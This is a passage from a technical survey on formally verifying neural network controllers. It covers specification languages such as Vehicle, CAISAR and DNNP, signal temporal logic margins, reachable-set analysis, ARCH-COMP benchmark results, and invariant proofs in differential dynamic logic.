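A general-purpose constraint solver would accept these equations as they are. VNN-LIB has no place for $r_{now}$ and $r_{before}$, because a query can only refer to values in the network. The compiler therefore solves for them, which gives $r_{now} = 8x_0 - 4$ and $r_{before} = 8x_1 - 4$, and substitutes the results everywhere. Both inputs now have to lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the two ways of breaking the rule become

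$$16x_0 - 8x_1 + y \le 2.75 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 16x_0 - 8x_1 + y \ge 5.25.$$

The 2025 version of Vehicle sends each case to the verifier Marabou as a separate query. If neither query has a solution, the property holds in metres. Both inequalities mix inputs with outputs, and verifiers that only track how one region maps to another cannot handle this. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) say they chose Marabou for this reason in an earlier paper, also called *Vehicle*.

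If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back into physical units. The tutorial's run of property 3 returns an encounter at 1,799.99 feet with a heading of 3.099997. The property only covers headings of at least 3.10, so this encounter lies just outside it, probably because of rounding. To know whether the network really violates the property, a user would have to run the network on inputs slightly further inside the range.

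The car needs two equations, but the general algorithm has to cope with much larger systems. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, by Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, describes that algorithm. A small image of handwriting has 784 pixels, and the standard method for solving linear equations takes time proportional to the cube of the number of equations. The algorithm therefore tries to solve for a whole tensor in one step, and solves for rows and single entries only if that fails. Without this shortcut, compilation soon became impractical even for fairly small networks. With it, compile time grew in proportion to input size for inputs of 100 to 6,000 numbers, and all ten ACAS Xu properties compiled into 42 queries in under half a second.

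Two further steps affect the number and size of the queries. First, a specification may contain an "or" whose branches imply different solutions, for instance if a physical quantity equals $x$ in one branch and $x + 2$ in the other. No single substitution is right for both, so the compiler splits the problem into cases. Second, the compiler merges repeated uses of a network on the same input. For example, the condition that $f(a)$ is above 0 and below 1 uses $f$ twice, and a naive translation would give the verifier two copies of the network, which can increase the solving time exponentially.

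### What the compiler cannot translate

The algorithm fails if the specification mixes "for all" and "there exists" so that one depends on the other, because a VNN-LIB query has only one implicit "there exists". Two nested "there exists" quantifiers work because the compiler can treat them as one.

The compiler also fails if it cannot work backwards from the network's inputs to the physical quantities. If it can solve only linear equations, the conversion can only multiply by constants and add, as ordinary scaling does. A network that takes the square of a distance as input requires a solver for quadratic equations. Even if the compiler can undo a conversion, the resulting constraints may be nonlinear, which few verifiers accept.

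Vehicle makes properties easier to read and write, but Daggitt and colleagues stress that it doesn't let users verify any property that Marabou couldn't already handle. Some specifications run to more than 300 lines, so a forbidden combination of quantifiers can be hard to find by eye. When translation fails, the compiler checks the types again under stricter rules and uses the result to explain which part of the specification caused the problem.

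### CAISAR and DNNP

CAISAR, the platform that passes one property to several verifiers, takes specifications in WhyML, an existing language for specifying and verifying ordinary programs. In CAISAR's ACAS Xu tutorial, the user still scales the bounds by hand and types them in to dozens of decimal places. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative in which the user defines the scaling in WhyML and CAISAR writes a new ONNX file with the scaling built into the network. The verifier then gets bounds in feet. Vehicle instead rewrites the constraints and leaves the network unchanged.

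Alberti and colleagues compared the ten ACAS Xu properties written with scaled bounds and in physical units, each on one network. The verifier PyRAT proved six properties in the scaled form and ran out of time on four. In physical units it proved only two, although the problem was mathematically the same. The verifier nnenum answered all ten in the scaled form. In physical units it answered seven, each within nine seconds, and crashed on three because of a known bug in how it reads ONNX files. The standard version of Marabou could not read the physical-unit files because they contain an operation it does not support. Its Python version could read them, but it reported counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9, which nnenum and the standard version of Marabou had both proved in the scaled form. Part of the difficulty is therefore poor support for unusual network files, which developers can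 fix. But the extra operations also slow verifiers down, because CAISAR handles the inputs one number at a time and verifiers work best on large arrays.

The same technique lets CAISAR verify properties that involve several networks. Its language could already express these properties, but CAISAR could not translate them into queries until version 2.0, which merges the networks into one file. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey describe CAISAR as restricted to a single use of a single network, which matches the 2022 paper they cite but not the current platform. Merged files still have the drawbacks described earlier, and such properties are easier to state than to check. Alberti and colleagues tried one property of two networks in sequence. nnenum and PyRAT timed out after an hour, and only Marabou's Python version gave an answer, which was that the property fails. Every verifier timed out on a second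 property, which required two networks to give nearly equal outputs.

DNNP is the property language of DNNV, and its specifications are Python programs. Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer (2021), in *DNNV*, chose Python so that users can import the code that prepared the training data into a property instead of copying constants by hand. In DNNV's version of property 3, the user enters 1,500 and 1,800 feet and Python calculates the scaled bounds. However, the variable in the "for all" is still the network's input, which is enough when a property only bounds each input separately. In the car's property, the measurements also appear in an expression with the output, so the user would have to write $8x_0 - 4$ for the current measurement and do the compiler's algebra by hand.

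DNNP's strength is that many verifiers can check properties written in it, including verifiers that accept only one kind of property. Suppose a network classifies clothes, and the rule is that whenever it recognises a coat, "pullover" must score at least as high as "sneaker". A verifier that only checks local robustness can't check this rule directly, so DNNV adds a few layers to the end of the network that classify each output as a violation or not. The verifier then checks whether the classification stays at "no violation". With such conversions, verifiers could run on 74 percent of existing benchmarks, up from 30 percent.

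| | Vehicle | CAISAR | DNNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Its own functional language | WhyML | Python |
| Treatment of the scaling | The compiler solves it into the constraints | The platform adds it to the network file | The author applies it to the bounds in Python |
| Verifiers | Marabou | 9 tools | 13 tools (in 2021) |
| Use for training and in theorem provers | Both | Neither | Neither |

CAISAR or DNNP is probably the better choice for a simple property and a network that is hard to verify, because both let the engineer try a second verifier, which often succeeds where the first one fails. Vehicle is better if the property has to fit into a larger proof. Its compiler now targets VNN-LIB 2.0, so its dependence on Marabou should matter less as more verifiers adopt that standard.

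### Training on the same text

Networks trained only on examples often break the properties their developers had in mind, so Vehicle can also compile a specification into a loss function, whose value training tries to reduce. This method, called differentiable logic, replaces "true or false" with a measure of how false a statement is. For the car, training would sample pairs of measurements between −3.25 and 3.25 and calculate $|c + 2r_{now} - r_{before}|$ for each. In a simple version, the loss is the amount by which the result exceeds the limit of 1.25, so a result of 1.5 gives a loss of 0.25 and anything below 1.25 gives zero. Vehicle offers five such translations, which differ in how they combine the numbers for statements joined by "and" or "or".

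Daggitt and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof in Agda that the loss function and the queries correspond to the same property. A developer who writes the two by hand has no such assurance. A low loss does not prove the property, because training only uses sampled points, so the developer still has to run the verifier afterwards.

### From the network to the whole car

The remaining third part of the proof shows that the rule about one decision keeps the car on the road. A theorem prover suits this step because it only involves the equations of the car and the wind. It is less suited to the network, which has more than 20,000 nodes in Daggitt and colleagues' 2022 paper. Earlier proofs in the theorem prover Coq, now called Rocq, had worked with networks of 10 or 20 nodes.

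Vehicle avoids this by keeping the network out of the theorem prover. For Agda, it generates a file that declares `controller` as a function with unknown contents and states the property `safe` in Agda's own language. In place of a proof, the file contains a call back to Vehicle, which looks up the verifier's result in a stored proof cache. The cache also holds a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. If the network is retrained, the Agda proof stops working until the new version passes verification. Without the cache, the verifier would have to rerun every time Agda rechecks the proof, which can be several times a minute.

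At first this worked only with Agda. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. One obstacle was that provers such as Agda and Rocq distinguish between conditions they can calculate and statements that need a proof. They can calculate whether a given number is below zero, but the statement that the network obeys a rule for all inputs needs a proof, because the prover does not have the network. Vehicle's language does not make this distinction, which many machine learning engineers would find unfamiliar, so the compiler now works it out for each expression. The compiler then produces an intermediate version of the specification, and translating that version for any one prover takes fewer than 1,000 lines of code.

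Vehicle has to use fractions in Agda because Agda's standard library has no agreed version of the real numbers. This is valid only if the network contains no functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. Only the Agda and Rocq versions use the proof cache. In Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, the network's property is an assumption, and the user must notice if the network has changed since verification.

The 2026 paper proves the same theorem about the car in all four provers. For every sequence of wind changes of at most 1 and sensor errors of at most 0.25, however long, the car ends within 3 metres of the centre. The proof repeats the calculation above: if the car is on the road, its measurements lie within 3.25 metres, so the network's property applies and the next position is on the road too.

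The theorem concerns a model in which the car has a position only at whole time steps. It also depends on Marabou's answer and Vehicle's translation being correct, which the theorem prover does not check. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that future verifiers will supply proofs that the theorem prover can check. The task did not need a network, since the formula $r_{before} - 2r_{now}$ solves it perfectly, and the 2022 paper calls a network of 20,000 nodes "complete overkill" for it. The example shows that the three parts of the proof fit together, but gives little indication of how hard each would be for a real car.

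The 2026 paper goes further with a simulated device that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. The network reads the current concentration of the drug and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The specification requires the current concentration plus the peak contribution of the new dose to stay below a safe limit. Marabou cannot process the exponentials in the formula for the peak, so the authors declared upper and lower estimates of them with `@parameter` and proved in Rocq that the exact values lie between the estimates. They trained a network on the specification and verified it with Marabou. A Rocq proof of about 1,200 lines then shows that the concentration never exceeds the limit, provided that each dose reaches its peak before the next is given. The theorem only rules out overdoses, so a device that never gave any drug would satisfy it. The Rocq proof holds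 whenever the body absorbs and eliminates the drug at different rates, but Marabou checks the network only for the rates that the user enters, so it must be run again for a patient with other rates.

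## How are requirements on whole trajectories written?

The theorem about the car in a crosswind covers every position the car will ever have, but a person had to write its proof. Many tools instead check requirements on trajectories automatically, over a limited time span. A trajectory is the path that the whole system's state follows. To check one, a tool therefore needs the plant's equations of motion, the set of possible initial states and the control period (the time between two decisions of the network), as well as the network and the formula.

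### Reach and avoid

The simplest requirements name states to stay out of and states to arrive in by a deadline $T$. If $x(t)$ is the state at time $t$, every trajectory from the initial set must satisfy

$$\forall t \in [0,T]:\; x(t) \notin \text{Unsafe} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists t \in [0,T]:\; x(t) \in \text{Goal}.$$

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook example of a reach-avoid property. A robot starts at rest within 0.1 of the point (3, 3) in each direction, and its goal is a square with sides of length 1 around (0, 0). An obstacle covering the square from (1, 1) to (2, 2) blocks the direct route. Every 0.2 seconds, a network reads the robot's position, heading and speed and sets its turn rate and acceleration. The robot must stay off the obstacle for 6 seconds and be in the goal at second 6.

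The condition on the goal is stricter than in the formula above, because a robot that crosses the goal at second 4 and drives on would fail. A looser version lets the robot hit the obstacle after it has reached the goal. "Reach the goal without hitting the obstacle" describes all of these versions about equally well, and none of them requires the robot to stop.

### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists developed for programs, can express that one event must follow another, which reach-avoid properties cannot. An example is the requirement that a small gap between two cars widen again soon. LTL describes a sequence of steps by combining statements that are true or false at each step, using "not", "and", "or" and four additional operators.

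| Operator | Meaning | Example for the car |
|---|---|---|
| next $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at the following step | After a command to accelerate, the next command is not to brake |
| always $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step | The gap always exceeds 5 metres |
| eventually $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step | The car eventually reaches its set speed |
| $\varphi$ until $\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some step, and $\varphi$ at every step before it | The car brakes until the gap is at least 10 metres |

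The operators can be nested, and their order matters. "Always eventually $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ keeps recurring, whereas "eventually always $\varphi$" means that $\varphi$ stays true from some step on.

LTL fits physical systems badly. Its "eventually" operator sets no deadline, so a car whose gap recovers after an hour still meets the requirement. A statement such as "the gap exceeds 5 metres" is true whether the gap is 5.01 metres or 50, so LTL doesn't capture the size of the margin. Its "next" operator assumes that time advances in discrete steps, but a car moves in continuous time.

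### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, uses continuous time, puts a time window on every temporal operator and works directly with real numbers. Its grammar fits on one line:

$$\varphi \;::=\; \text{true} \;\mid\; h(x) \ge 0 \;\mid\; \neg\varphi \;\mid\; \varphi_1 \land \varphi_2 \;\mid\; \varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2$$

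A formula is "true", a comparison, or a combination of smaller formulas. The function $h$ can be any function of the state, such as the gap minus 5. "Until" ($U$) is the only temporal operator in the grammar. At time $t$, the formula $\varphi_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi_2$ holds if $\varphi_2$ holds at some moment $t'$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$, and $\varphi_1$ holds from $t$ to $t'$. The other two are abbreviations:

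$$F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi = \text{true}\; U_{[a,b]}\,\varphi \;\;\text{(eventually)}, \qquad G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi = \neg F_{[a,b]}\,\neg\varphi \;\;\text{(always)}.$$

Each window counts from the moment at which its part of the formula applies. In 2024, Lercher and Althoff, in *Using Four-Valued Signal Temporal Logic for Incremental Verification of Hybrid Systems*, used this for an automated car that has to change lanes:

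$$G_{[0,4]}\,(p \notin O) \;\land\; F_{[0,4]}\,G_{[0,1]}\,(p \in L).$$

Here $p$ is the car's position, $O$ the area that other vehicles occupy and $L$ the right lane. The first half forbids collisions for 4 seconds, although the planned trajectories last 5 seconds and the requirement in words covers all 5. The second half requires the car to be in the right lane at some moment in the next 4 seconds and to stay there for at least 1 second.

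Definitions of "until" also differ at the endpoints. *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2025) requires $\varphi_1$ to hold at $t$ and $t'$ as well as between them, while Lercher and Althoff require it only strictly between them. Consider "the gap is below 10 until it is at least 10", for a gap that grows steadily from 8 to 12 metres. The formula is true under Lercher and Althoff's definition, but no trajectory can satisfy it under the other, because the gap at $t'$ would have to be both below 10 and at least 10.

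### The satisfaction margin

STL can also assign a number to a trajectory, which shows by how much the trajectory meets or breaks the formula. The literature calls this number robustness, but it has nothing to do with the local robustness of a network, so "satisfaction margin" is clearer. Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, give the usual recursive definition. With $\rho(\varphi, t)$ for the margin of $\varphi$ at time $t$, it reads

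$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(h(x) \ge 0,\; t) &= h(x(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi,\; t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \land \varphi_2,\; t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\, \rho(\varphi_2,t)\big) \\
\rho(\varphi_1\, U_{[a,b]}\, \varphi_2,\; t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\; \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

So "always" takes the smallest margin in its window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "or" takes the larger of its two margins. "If $\varphi_1$ then $\varphi_2$" is the same as "not $\varphi_1$, or $\varphi_2$", so its margin is the larger of $-\rho(\varphi_1)$ and $\rho(\varphi_2)$.

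Suppose a sensor on the car records gaps of 12, 9, 6, 7 and 11 metres at seconds 0 to 4. The first requirement is that the gap always exceeds 5 metres, $G_{[0,4]}(gap > 5)$. The second is that whenever the gap is below 8 metres, it exceeds 10 within 2 seconds:

$$G_{[0,4]}\big(gap < 8 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{[0,2]}(gap > 10)\big).$$

| Second | Gap | Gap − 5 | Gap − 8 ("not below 8") | Largest value of gap − 10 in the next 2 seconds | Margin of the if-then statement |
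|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | −1 | at least 1 | at least 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 3 | at least 1 | at least 3 |

The smallest entry in the third column is 1, so the first requirement holds with a margin of 1 metre. For the second requirement, the windows that start at seconds 3 and 4 extend past the end of the record, but later samples could only raise the maximums over these windows, so the smallest entry in the last column would remain 1.

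The margin is 1 at both second 1 and second 2, but for different reasons. At second 1 the gap is 1 metre too large for the condition to apply, while at second 2 the condition applies and the gap later exceeds 10 metres by 1 metre. The margin also ignores timing within a window, so a gap that reached 11 metres immediately would score the same as one that reached it at the last permitted moment.

A formula can mix units as well. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic*, tune a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to satisfy

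$$G_{[1,5]}(h \ge 0.9) \;\land\; G_{[0,5]}(h \le 1.4) \;\land\; G_{[3,5]}(|\dot h| \le 0.1),$$

where $h$ is the height in metres and $\dot h$ the vertical speed in metres per second. The margin is the smallest of three numbers, two in metres and one in metres per second. It can never exceed 0.1, because even a drone that hovers perfectly still has a speed margin of only 0.1. Measuring speed in centimetres per second would multiply that part by 100 without changing which flights satisfy the formula. The sign of a margin is therefore more informative than its size, except at exactly zero. Beaudin and colleagues count zero as satisfied, but if the gap is exactly 5 metres, "at least 5" and "not at least 5" both have margin zero and only one of them is true.

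### Missing samples

If the record ends at second 3, "always above 5" has no verdict, because the missing gap could be 4 metres, but the formula's margin can no longer exceed 1. A single bad sample refutes an "always" formula, and only a complete record can confirm it. The reverse is true of an "eventually" formula, which a single good sample confirms and only a complete record can refute.

The second requirement depends entirely on the missing sample. The gap is 6 metres at second 2 and 7 at second 3, so it has to exceed 10 at second 4. The margin is 1, as before, if the missing value is 11, and −2 if it is 7.

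Even a complete record leaves out what happens between samples. The gap is 6 metres at second 2 and 7 metres at second 3, but it could have fallen below 5 metres in between. A limit on how fast the gap can change also limits how far it can fall. If it changes by at most 3 metres per second, it cannot fall below $(6 + 7 - 3)/2 = 5$ metres. But the record shows the gap rising by 4 metres between seconds 3 and 4. At 4 metres per second, the gap could have fallen to 4.5 metres between seconds 2 and 3, if the cars could change speed abruptly enough.

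### From one trajectory to all of them

A margin describes only one trajectory, but even a small initial set contains infinitely many starting points. Beaudin and colleagues tune their drone on sampled trajectories with one-second steps and call the result only "empirically satisfied". To cover all trajectories, they then compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time.

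For a learned controller, the tool alternates between bounding the outputs the network can give for the current set of states and bounding where the plant can go under those outputs before the next decision. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, describe this as unrolling the control loop. The exact set is usually impossible to compute, so tools compute a larger one that is certain to contain it. Each computed set covers a whole interval of time, so it includes any dip between samples.

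Lercher and Althoff explain the next step with a simple system. A quantity $x$ starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and grows at a rate between 0.9 and 1.1 per second. The requirement is that $x$ exceeds 1 at some moment in the next 5 seconds, written $F_{[0,5]}(x > 1)$. At time $t$, the reachable set is the interval from $-0.5 + 0.9t$ to $0.5 + 1.1t$. The whole set lies below 1 until about 0.45 seconds and above 1 after about 1.67 seconds. Between those times, it contains states on both sides of 1, so "$x > 1$" is neither true nor false of the whole set.

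A third truth value, "unknown", covers this case. Besset and colleagues write it as [0, 1], the set of both ordinary truth values. "Unknown and false" is false, "unknown or true" is true, and "unknown and true" is unknown. The formula "$x > 1$ or $x \le 1$" is unknown when the set of states includes values of $x$ on both sides of 1, even though every state satisfies it.

Reachable sets lose more information when the requirement uses "eventually". To prove $F_{[0,5]}(x > 1)$ from them, the tool must find a single moment when all trajectories are above 1, such as second 1.8. Suppose $x$ must instead lie between 1 and 1.5 at some moment. Every trajectory passes through that range, but at different times. The reachable set is always at least 1 wide, so it never fits inside the range, and the verdict is unknown even though the set is exact. Splitting the initial set and analysing the parts separately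 solves this. With ten parts of width 0.1, the reachable set from each part fits inside the range at some moment, which proves the requirement.

"False" is a rare verdict for a similar reason. It means that every trajectory in the set violates the formula, although one violation is enough to make the controller unsafe. A system in which half the trajectories crash gets "unknown". Tools usually refute a property by searching for one bad trajectory in simulation. The tool CORA then repeats that run with reachable sets, because rounding could have distorted the simulation.

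Lercher and Althoff add a fourth value, "inconclusive", for times that the tool has not yet analysed. After 1 second of the simple example, $x$ lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and the verdict is inconclusive, so the tool continues. After 1.8 seconds, the tool has proved the formula and can skip the remaining 3.2 seconds. If the verdict were "unknown", the tool would need more precise sets, because analysing a longer period would not help.

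Several earlier methods already used the value "unknown", but reachset temporal logic, into which Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues translated STL in 2016, has only two truth values. Its formulas refer directly to the sequence of computed sets. As *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) explains, one of its operators requires a condition to hold for all states in a set. It also has a "next" operator, which makes sense again because the analysis proceeds in steps. Lercher and Althoff tested their own method and this older one on a ball dropped from about 1 metre, with the requirement that within 0.1 seconds it is falling and keeps falling until it is less than 1 centimetre above the ground. The ball meets this requirement. Their own method returned "unknown" with steps of 0.01 seconds and proved the requirement with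 steps of 0.002 seconds. The older method returned "false", which in its case only means "not proved".

Smaller steps take longer to compute, and most of the extra precision is wasted on times for which the result was already clear. Besset and colleagues therefore trace an "unknown" result back through the formula to the sets that caused it, and recompute only those sets.

### What ARCH-COMP asked in 2025 and 2026

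ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous systems and hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with sudden switches. One category is for plants with neural network controllers. The organisers call this category friendly and do not rank the tools. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV. All except NNV returned in 2026. The 12 benchmarks and the overall results stayed the same. Some benchmarks have several instances, with different controllers or initial conditions.

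| Benchmark | Requirement | Result in both years |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance for 5 seconds | Proved |
| TORA (a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating arm) | Stay in a box for 20 seconds, or reach a box within 5 | 3 proved |
| Unicycle | Reach a box within 10 seconds | Proved |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance by climbing or descending) | Keep more than 100 feet of vertical distance for 10 steps | 3 proved, 5 refuted |
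| Single pendulum | Keep the angle between 0 and 1 from second 0.5 to second 1 | Proved |
| Double pendulum | Stay in a box for 1 second, or for 0.4 | 1 proved, 1 refuted |
| Airplane | Stay in a box for 2 seconds | Refuted |
| Attitude control | Avoid a box for 3 seconds | Proved |
| Quadrotor | Reach a band of altitudes and remain there, over 5 seconds | Proved |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 seconds | Open |
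| Navigation (the robot described above) | Avoid the obstacle for 6 seconds and be in the goal at second 6 | 2 proved |
| Cart-pole | Stay within 0.001 of perfect balance from second 8 to second 10 | Open |

Of the 23 instances, 14 were proved by at least one tool, seven were refuted, and two remained open. The requirements are simple compared with what STL allows. In each one, the state must stay inside or outside some region during a time window, or reach a region by a deadline. Only the navigation task clearly combines avoiding with reaching, and no requirement has the form "whenever A happens, B follows within 2 seconds".

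Automatic checking of hybrid systems has mostly been limited to reachability and invariants, which are conditions that always hold, according to *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, the project page of an STL tool from POSTECH. Methods that use reachable sets to design controllers have similar limits. *An Operator-based approach to STL* (Rousseas and Dimarogonas, 2026) reports that most of them accept only formulas with at most one level of nested temporal operators. Even "eventually A and eventually B" is awkward for them, because a robot may have time to reach A or B but not both. Choi and colleagues deal with this by trying every order of visits.

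The two open instances are hard for different reasons. The cart-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so 10 seconds contain 500 decisions, and the error in the reachable set can grow with each one. CORA found a proof only after shrinking the initial set to 40 percent of its size in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 percent of the volume. For the docking spacecraft, Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The spacecraft can also start close to that limit, which is about 0.403 at the closest initial position, while the highest initial speed is 0.396. JuliaReach proved the property after halving the range of initial velocities.

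Some of the verdicts also depend on how the tools modelled the system. The networks are meant to act at fixed intervals, but immrax models them as acting continuously. For the single pendulum, immrax found a trajectory that enters the permitted range too late, whereas the other tools proved the property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. The VerticalCAS requirement covers every acceleration the pilot might choose, but the tools checked only two fixed strategies, in which the pilot always chooses the middle value or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together at that step. The second strategy may not be the worst overall, because a different choice now can change later advisories. The three proofs therefore cover less than the stated requirement, but the five refutations remain valid.

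The organisers still distribute the specifications as plain text, which has led to errors and ambiguities. The report gives climb rates for VerticalCAS of 1,500 and 2,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound, so the unit must be feet per minute. The quadrotor has to reach its altitude band and remain there "with a time horizon of 5 s", but the text sets no time by which it must arrive. Under a literal reading, being in the band at second 5 would be enough. For attitude control, the text first says the system should not reach the unsafe set, then says the aim is to show that this specification does not hold. Three tools proved that the system avoids the set. The results table lists immrax as having refuted the property, but the accompanying text says immrax verified it. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a standard format like VNN-LIB for such benchmarks, which would at least specify the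 initial set and the type of property.

### One benchmark in full: adaptive cruise control

Two cars drive in the same lane, and a network controls the one behind. For each car, with position $x$, speed $v$, acceleration $a$ and commanded acceleration $c$, the equations of motion are

$$\dot x = v, \qquad \dot v = a, \qquad \dot a = -2a + 2c - 0.0001\,v^2.$$

The last term stands for air drag, and the other two make the acceleration follow the command with a lag of about half a second. The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, then brakes with $c = -2$. The following car starts at 10 to 11 metres, at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. Its network has five layers of 20 neurons. Every 0.1 seconds, the network takes the set speed of 30 metres per second, the desired time gap of 1.4 seconds, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the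 relative speed, and outputs the following car's $c$.

With $D$ for the distance between the cars and $v_{ego}$ for the speed of the car behind, the requirement in STL is

$$G_{[0,5]}\,\big(D - (10 + 1.4\,v_{ego}) \ge 0\big).$$

This property is much stricter than a collision check, which is how the report introduces it. At 30 metres per second the safe distance is 52 metres, so a gap of 50 metres violates the property. All four tools proved it in 2026, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds, although immrax again assumed continuous control. NNV also proved it in 2025, in 27 seconds.

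However, the requirement barely tests the network, because a controller that never brakes satisfies it. The initial gap is at least 79 metres. Suppose the network held the car's speed at 30.2 metres per second. By second 5, the lead car would have slowed to about 23 metres per second, and in the worst case the gap would have shrunk to 67 metres, still almost 15 metres more than the minimum allowed. The gap would first fall below the minimum after about 6.6 seconds, but the specification covers only the first 5 seconds.

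## How can safety for unlimited time be reduced to a check on the network?

The cruise control benchmark stops after 5 seconds, so a controller that never brakes passes it. A limit of one minute would expose that controller, but long limits are hard to check. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert* that the errors in reachable sets compound until a tool can no longer prove anything. Recent work still sets a limit. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines the problem over a fixed number of time steps. Any time limit is unsatisfactory for cruise control because, as Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) argue in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, the safety of a car should not depend on how long the trip is.

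### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds forever. The proof about the car in a crosswind used one. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, state what has to be proved:

$$Init \Rightarrow Inv, \qquad Inv \land Next \Rightarrow Inv', \qquad Inv \Rightarrow Safe.$$

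$Next$ describes one step of the controller and the plant together, and $Inv'$ is the invariant applied to the state after that step. None of the three conditions involves the number of steps.

The safety condition itself often fails the middle requirement. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a wall 8 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $10^2/(2 \cdot 5) = 10$ metres to stop. The condition "the distance to the wall is positive" is true now, but no controller can keep it true. A usable invariant must ensure that the car can still stop, so it must require $d > v^2/(2 \cdot 5)$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall and $v$ is the speed.

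### Differential dynamic logic

André Platzer's differential dynamic logic (dL) is a language for such proofs. It describes the controller and the plant as one hybrid program, whose instructions include differential equations as well as the usual ones.

| Instruction | Notation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | $x := e$ | Gives $x$ the value of $e$ |
| Free choice | $x := *$ | Gives $x$ any real value |
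| Test | $?Q$ | Continues if $Q$ is true and otherwise discards the run |
| Differential equation | $x' = e \;\&\; Q$ | Lets $x$ change at rate $e$ for any length of time during which $Q$ holds |
| Either-or | $\alpha \cup \beta$ | Runs $\alpha$ or $\beta$ |
| Sequence | $\alpha;\, \beta$ | Runs $\alpha$, then $\beta$ |
| Loop | $\alpha^*$ | Runs $\alpha$ any number of times, including zero |

The formula $[\alpha]\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds after every run of $\alpha$. A differential equation may stop at any moment and a loop after any number of rounds, so every moment of every trajectory is the end of some run. The formula therefore requires $\varphi$ to hold throughout every trajectory. Engineers prove such formulas in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL.

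Free choice lets one proof cover many controllers. The program contains a control envelope instead of a particular controller. The envelope picks any action and then tests whether it is permitted. At least one action must be able to pass the test, because otherwise every run would be discarded and $[\alpha]\varphi$ would be true for any $\varphi$.

### A car in one dimension

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the method with a deliberately unrealistic car. Its position is a single number $p$, which must stay positive. The controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, with immediate effect, and runs at least once every $T$ seconds. The envelope and the plant are

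$$\begin{aligned}
ctrl &\;=\; v := *;\; ?(p + Tv > 0) \\
plant &\;=\; t := 0;\; \{\,p' = v,\; t' = 1 \;\&\; t \le T\,\}
\end{aligned}$$

The clock $t$ forces the motion to stop after at most $T$ seconds, so that the controller gets another turn. The claim to prove is

$$T > 0 \land p > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; [(ctrl;\, plant)^*]\; p > 0.$$

In this simple case, the safety condition $p > 0$, together with $T > 0$, is an invariant. It holds at the start by assumption. Now suppose $p > 0$ and the controller has chosen a permitted $v$. After $s$ seconds, where $0 \le s \le T$, the car is at $p + sv$. If $v$ is zero or positive, then $p + sv \ge p > 0$. If $v$ is negative, the position is lowest at the end of the period, so $p + sv \ge p + Tv > 0$. The position therefore stays positive throughout each step and, by induction, forever. The controller always has a permitted choice, since $v = 0$ passes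 the test.

With $T = 0.5$ seconds and $p = 10$ metres, the envelope permits any velocity above −20 metres per second. It cannot permit −20 or lower, because the car might then reach $p = 0$ before the controller runs again.

### From the envelope to the network

The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope. What remains is to show that a given network does. Write $f(p)$ for the velocity that the network chooses at position $p$. The network has to respect the test wherever the invariant holds:

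$$\forall p:\; p > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; p + T f(p) > 0.$$

This is an input-output property of a single decision. Time appears only through the constant $T$.

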